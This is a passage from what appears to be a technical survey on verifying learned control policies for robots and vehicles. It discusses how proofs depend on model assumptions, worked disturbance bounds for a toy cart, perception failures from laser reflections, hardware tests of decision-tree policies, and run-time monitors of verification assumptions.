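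In the second case, the shield can be limited to the states that the proof does not cover. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) verifies as much of a robot's policy as possible and lets the shield act only in the remaining region. In its tests, this led to no violations and few overrides. Some policies rarely entered the unproved region, so its size did not determine how often the shield acted. An engineer could use a similar division for a MountainCar tree with a proof for 99% of the start positions. The controller would check the position once, at the start, and use a second tree, with its own proof, for the remaining 1%.

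## How far a result in a model carries to the real system

A proof applies to the model it uses, and the machine may behave differently. Simulator scores have the same weakness, except that a simulator's assumptions are often buried in its code. Most of the proofs described so far rely on some or all of these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | How the failure shows | How to widen the proof | What to check at run time |
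|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | worn brakes, a heavier load | predictions drift away from measurements | add a disturbance, or a range for mass and friction | each prediction against the next measurement |
| Linear or Taylor approximation | the system moves outside the region where the approximation is accurate | errors grow with angle or speed | add a bound on the approximation error | whether the state is still in that region |
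| Exact arithmetic | the controller rounds its constants or sums | a different action near a threshold | verify the rounded constants, and allow either action near a threshold | logged actions against a more precise calculation |
| Perfect sensors | noise, delays, missing readings | the action suits the reading but not the true state | cover every reading within an error limit | two sensors against each other |
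| Stated start set | someone switches the system on in another state | a violation although the model is accurate | enlarge the start set | the state before starting |
| Other agents behave as modelled | another driver brakes harder than expected | near misses in traffic | allow the worst plausible behaviour | the speed and braking of nearby cars |

### Adding a disturbance to a proof

The one-variable cart from the section on closed-loop proofs shows how much error a proof can absorb. Its policy pushes right (a = +1) if x ≤ 0 and left (a = −1) otherwise, and its safe set is |x| ≤ 0.5. Let w stand for everything the model leaves out:

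```
x′ = 0.9x + 0.2a + w
```

Without w, one step takes every state in [−0.5, 0.5] into [−0.25, 0.25]. If |w| never exceeds 0.25, the next state is still in [−0.5, 0.5], so the safe set is an inductive invariant and the cart stays safe forever.

If w can reach 0.3, the proof fails:

```
from x = 0:     0.9 × 0   + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5
from x = 0.5:   0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.55
```

The cart is allowed to start at x = 0, so this violation is real and no other invariant can make the proof succeed. The limit of 0.25 on w is exact, although a small excess takes longer to push the cart out of the safe set. With w at 0.26 in every step, the cart leaves the set at the fifth step, so a proof that covers only four steps would still succeed.

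An engineer can divide the 0.25 among different sources of error. If the true coefficient of x is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the error inside the safe set is at most 0.025. A motor that is up to 20% too strong or too weak adds up to 0.04. That leaves 0.185 for gusts, slopes and anything else.

Sensor errors and delays work differently because they change the action. If the position reading is off by up to 0.055, the policy may push the wrong way near the centre, but the cart stays safe even with the full disturbance of 0.25. Delaying every action by one step is much more harmful because the policy can then push outwards twice in a row, which reduces the largest disturbance the cart can tolerate to about 0.06.

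The method of Zhu and colleagues includes a disturbance term of this kind, which in their lane-keeping task represents the curvature of the road. They assume that an engineer can estimate tight limits for the term at run time by fitting a normal distribution to measurements. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the engineer has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off at four standard deviations, about one step in 16,000 exceeds it. At their 100 steps per second, that would happen every two to three minutes if the errors were independent. The proof no longer covers a run once it includes such a step, although the step need not cause a violation.

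The same term can cover approximation errors. Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as sin η with Taylor polynomials. The third-degree polynomial η − η³/6 is too low by only about 0.01% at 20 degrees but by 7.5% at 90 degrees. This error makes an inverted pendulum look safer than it is, because the model underestimates how strongly gravity pulls the pendulum over. Marzari and colleagues say that multi-step verification needs dynamics that are either known or conservatively approximated.

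### Changing the environment after training

The same 2019 study tested what happens when the environment changes. Besides the longer CartPole pole described earlier, there were three other changes. In each case, a neural network trained for the original task ran in the new environment, first alone and then with a new shield:

| Change | Failures without shield | Time to build the new shield | Interventions by the new shield |
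|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| New obstacle for the self-driving car | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

The new shields prevented the failures, but Zhu and colleagues built each one from a model that already included the new mass, length or obstacle. The tests therefore measure how quickly someone can replace a proof after learning what has changed. They don't show whether an old program would have stayed safe if nobody had noticed the change.

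A rough calculation shows what could happen. Their first pendulum program was a = −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. Assume that the pendulum is a 1 kg weight on a light rod 1 metre long, and that a is a torque in newton-metres. Near the upright position, gravity pulls the pendulum over with a torque of m·g·l per radian of lean, and the program pushes back with 12.05 per radian:

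| Pendulum | Gravity, per radian | Program, per radian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 12.05 | returns to upright |
| 0.15 m longer | 11.3 | 12.05 | returns to upright more slowly |
| 0.3 kg heavier | 12.7 | 12.05 | comes to rest leaning at about 33 degrees |

The heavier pendulum would still meet the original 90-degree safety limit, so a pass/fail test against that limit might not reveal the problem. But the pendulum would exceed the stricter 30-degree limit that Zhu and colleagues suggest for a vehicle like a Segway.

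The unseen TORCS tracks were also a change of environment, but those drivers had no closed-loop proof that could fail.

### Perception outside the proof

Most proofs about programmatic policies cover a program that receives symbolic inputs, such as a position or an angle, but not the camera or laser scanner that produces them. Suppose someone has proved that a car will stop in time if its program brakes whenever a pedestrian is less than 15 metres away. If the vision system misses the pedestrian, the program receives no distance and does not brake, so the car hits the pedestrian even though the proof is correct.

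Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to require symbolic inputs for safety-critical systems, because most verification already needs a symbolic model of the dynamics. They say such models exist for most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. That may be true of a robot's mechanics, but its sensors can be much harder to model.

An experiment with a small racing car illustrates the problem. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer the car through a hallway with right-angled turns. The only inputs were 21 distances from a laser scanner. For seven of 12 networks, a verifier proved that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a 20-centimetre-wide range. The researchers then covered most of the reflective surfaces in a real hallway with the same dimensions, and each network drove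 there ten times. Afterwards, they repeated the test with the surfaces uncovered. These are the runs without a collision, added up from their results for each network:

| | Proved safe (7 networks) | No proof (5 networks) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective surfaces covered | 64 of 70 | 45 of 50 | 109 of 120 |
| Surfaces left as they were | 47 of 70 | 29 of 50 | 76 of 120 |

A laser ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away from the scanner, which then reports open space where there is a wall. In the model, every ray returns the correct distance. One network verified in this model had nine safe runs with the shiny surfaces covered and none with them uncovered.

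When the hallway resembled the model, networks with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and networks without one in 90%, although Ivanov and colleagues write that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour there. The training algorithm mattered more in the uncovered hallway, where networks trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs and those trained with DDPG in only 22. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) also attributes the accidents to reflected rays.

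After the crashes, the researchers added the fault to their simulator by deleting five rays near the corner. The simulated results resembled the real ones:

| Network | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, smaller | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, larger | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, smaller | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, larger | 83% | 9 of 10 |

A simulator can therefore reveal such a weakness once someone knows which fault to simulate, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that tolerated the missing rays.

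Replacing these networks with programs would probably not have made the proofs much easier. The network took up only about 10% of the verification time, and the car and its laser scanner took up most of the rest. The verifier could handle about 40 rays, while the real scanner produces 1,081.

One way to include perception is to prove safety for every reading within an error bound. This works for small errors but not for a missed pedestrian. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead derives what the rest of the system needs from perception. For the one-variable cart with disturbances up to 0.25, the sensor only has to report the correct side of the centre when the cart is more than about 0.055 from it. A reading of 0.05 at x = 0.45 would be harmless despite the large error, because the policy would still push left. Engineers can use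 this weaker requirement to test and monitor the perception system.

### Programmatic policies on physical machines

Few researchers have tested programmatic policies on physical robots or vehicles. No study seems to combine a closed-loop proof for such a policy with a count of its violations on a real machine.

*Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed hardware test of a learned tree. The test used a real cart on a track, with a metal rod almost a metre long hanging from it. The policy had to swing the rod up and balance it, choosing every 0.1 seconds whether to move the cart left, move it right or do nothing. A neural network first learned the task on the same machine, and the trees then learned to imitate it over repeated rounds, much as in DAgger.

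| | Test episodes | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 100 | 7,139 | 1,517 |
| Best tree | 5 | 7,595 | 827 |

The tree matched its teacher, but the difference between them is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the data cannot show that the tree was better. Engelhardt and colleagues also picked this tree from about 100 candidates because of its score in these same five episodes, so that score is probably too high. The tree still had 498 leaves after pruning that left every decision unchanged.

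The result shows that a tree can control the machine despite real delays, sensor noise and wear. It does not show that a policy can work on a machine after training in a simulator, because both the teacher and the trees learned on the machine itself. It also provides little evidence about safety, since even if all five episodes stayed within the limits for the cart and rod, the violation rate could be as high as 45%.

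Longer tests would be slow because each episode lasts up to 100 seconds and is followed by a 90-second pause to let the rod hang still before the next one. Testing 100 trees for five episodes each takes about 26 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a single tree's violation rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation, or more than six days of continuous running.

The machine's hinge also had friction, which the CartPole simulator leaves out. When the rod came to rest exactly upright, this friction sometimes held it there without any further action, which made the task easier than in the simulator.

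Programs for robot soccer did move from simulation to real robots. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020), in *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis*, learned them from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. One example looks like this in plainer notation:

```
if already kicking, or (distance to ball < 150 and relative speed < 100):  kick
else if ball speed > 100:                                                  intercept the ball
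else:                                                                      go to the ball
```

The thresholds no longer fit on the real robots. Holtz and colleagues report that after a few human corrections to the thresholds, the programs did almost as well as in simulation. Readable programs are practical here because an engineer can correct a few numbers and keep the logic, although they have to redo any proof.

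*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) used a learned tree to control one of 14 small robot cars on a figure-of-eight course. It presents the run as a demonstration that physical robots can perform the behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate.

Recent hardware work mostly uses code written by language models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes HuGo, a system where a language model writes high-level code for a humanoid robot and a separate neural network controls the body. The code ran on a real robot, but a proof about it would have to make assumptions about the neural network, just as other proofs make assumptions about a motor. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) studies how human guidance and simulated experiments can help improve such programs when physical trials are scarce. The robot arm that missed the light switch,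 described in the section on checking programs, is another hardware test of this kind.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A wrong model can undermine a proof, but one advantage of a proof with explicit assumptions over a good simulator score is that an engineer knows from it what to monitor. For example, the proof for the disturbed cart gives a limit of 0.25 for w. A thousand successful test episodes give no such limit, even if the disturbances were recorded, because they do not show how much more the policy could tolerate.

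*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes turning these conditions into run-time guards that trigger a fail-safe action. For the cart, a guard can compare each new position with the model's prediction:

```
error = new position − (0.9 × old position + 0.2 × action)

alarm if |error| > 0.25
```

In the earlier example, the alarm would sound when the cart moves from 0 to 0.5, one step before it leaves the safe set. The alarm is useful only if a backup can still keep the cart in that set. With another disturbance of 0.3, the policy's strongest push to the left is too weak to do so, and the backup would need to push at least 25% harder.

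The guard can also miss a failure completely. Suppose the position sensor is stuck at zero. The policy keeps pushing right, and even without a disturbance the cart moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.38 and then 0.542, which is unsafe. At every step, the model predicts a position of 0.2 and the sensor reports 0, a difference too small to trigger the alarm. A second sensor would reveal the fault.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested more sophisticated monitors in simulation on two tasks. One was MountainCar with noisy sensors and a hill that was sometimes 40% steeper than assumed in the proof. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins jammed in about a third of the runs. Both controllers were neural networks, but the monitors need only observations and a model, so they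 would also work with a programmatic policy.

Each task had two monitors. One estimated the probability that the system was in a condition covered by the proof, and the other checked whether recent observations fitted the model. Multiplying their outputs gives an overall confidence, so 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.63.

The assumptions predicted safety well. When they did not hold, MountainCar succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. Detecting when they did not hold was harder. Given one moment from a safe run and one from an unsafe run, the combined monitor assigned higher confidence to the safe one 78% of the time for MountainCar and 82% for the vehicle, compared with 50% for guessing. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety", which seems right given this accuracy.

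A monitor also cannot check an assumption that nobody thought of, such as one about friction in a hinge. Even for known assumptions, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that software cannot directly monitor every verified property at run time.

Sometimes a monitor detects the problem too late. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car needs one second to react before braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes equally hard, a gap of 20 metres is just enough. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car needs a gap of about 28 metres. A 20-metre gap is already too short by the time the rear car's sensors detect the harder braking, so the engineer has to include that braking in the proof and make the car keep the longer gap from the start.
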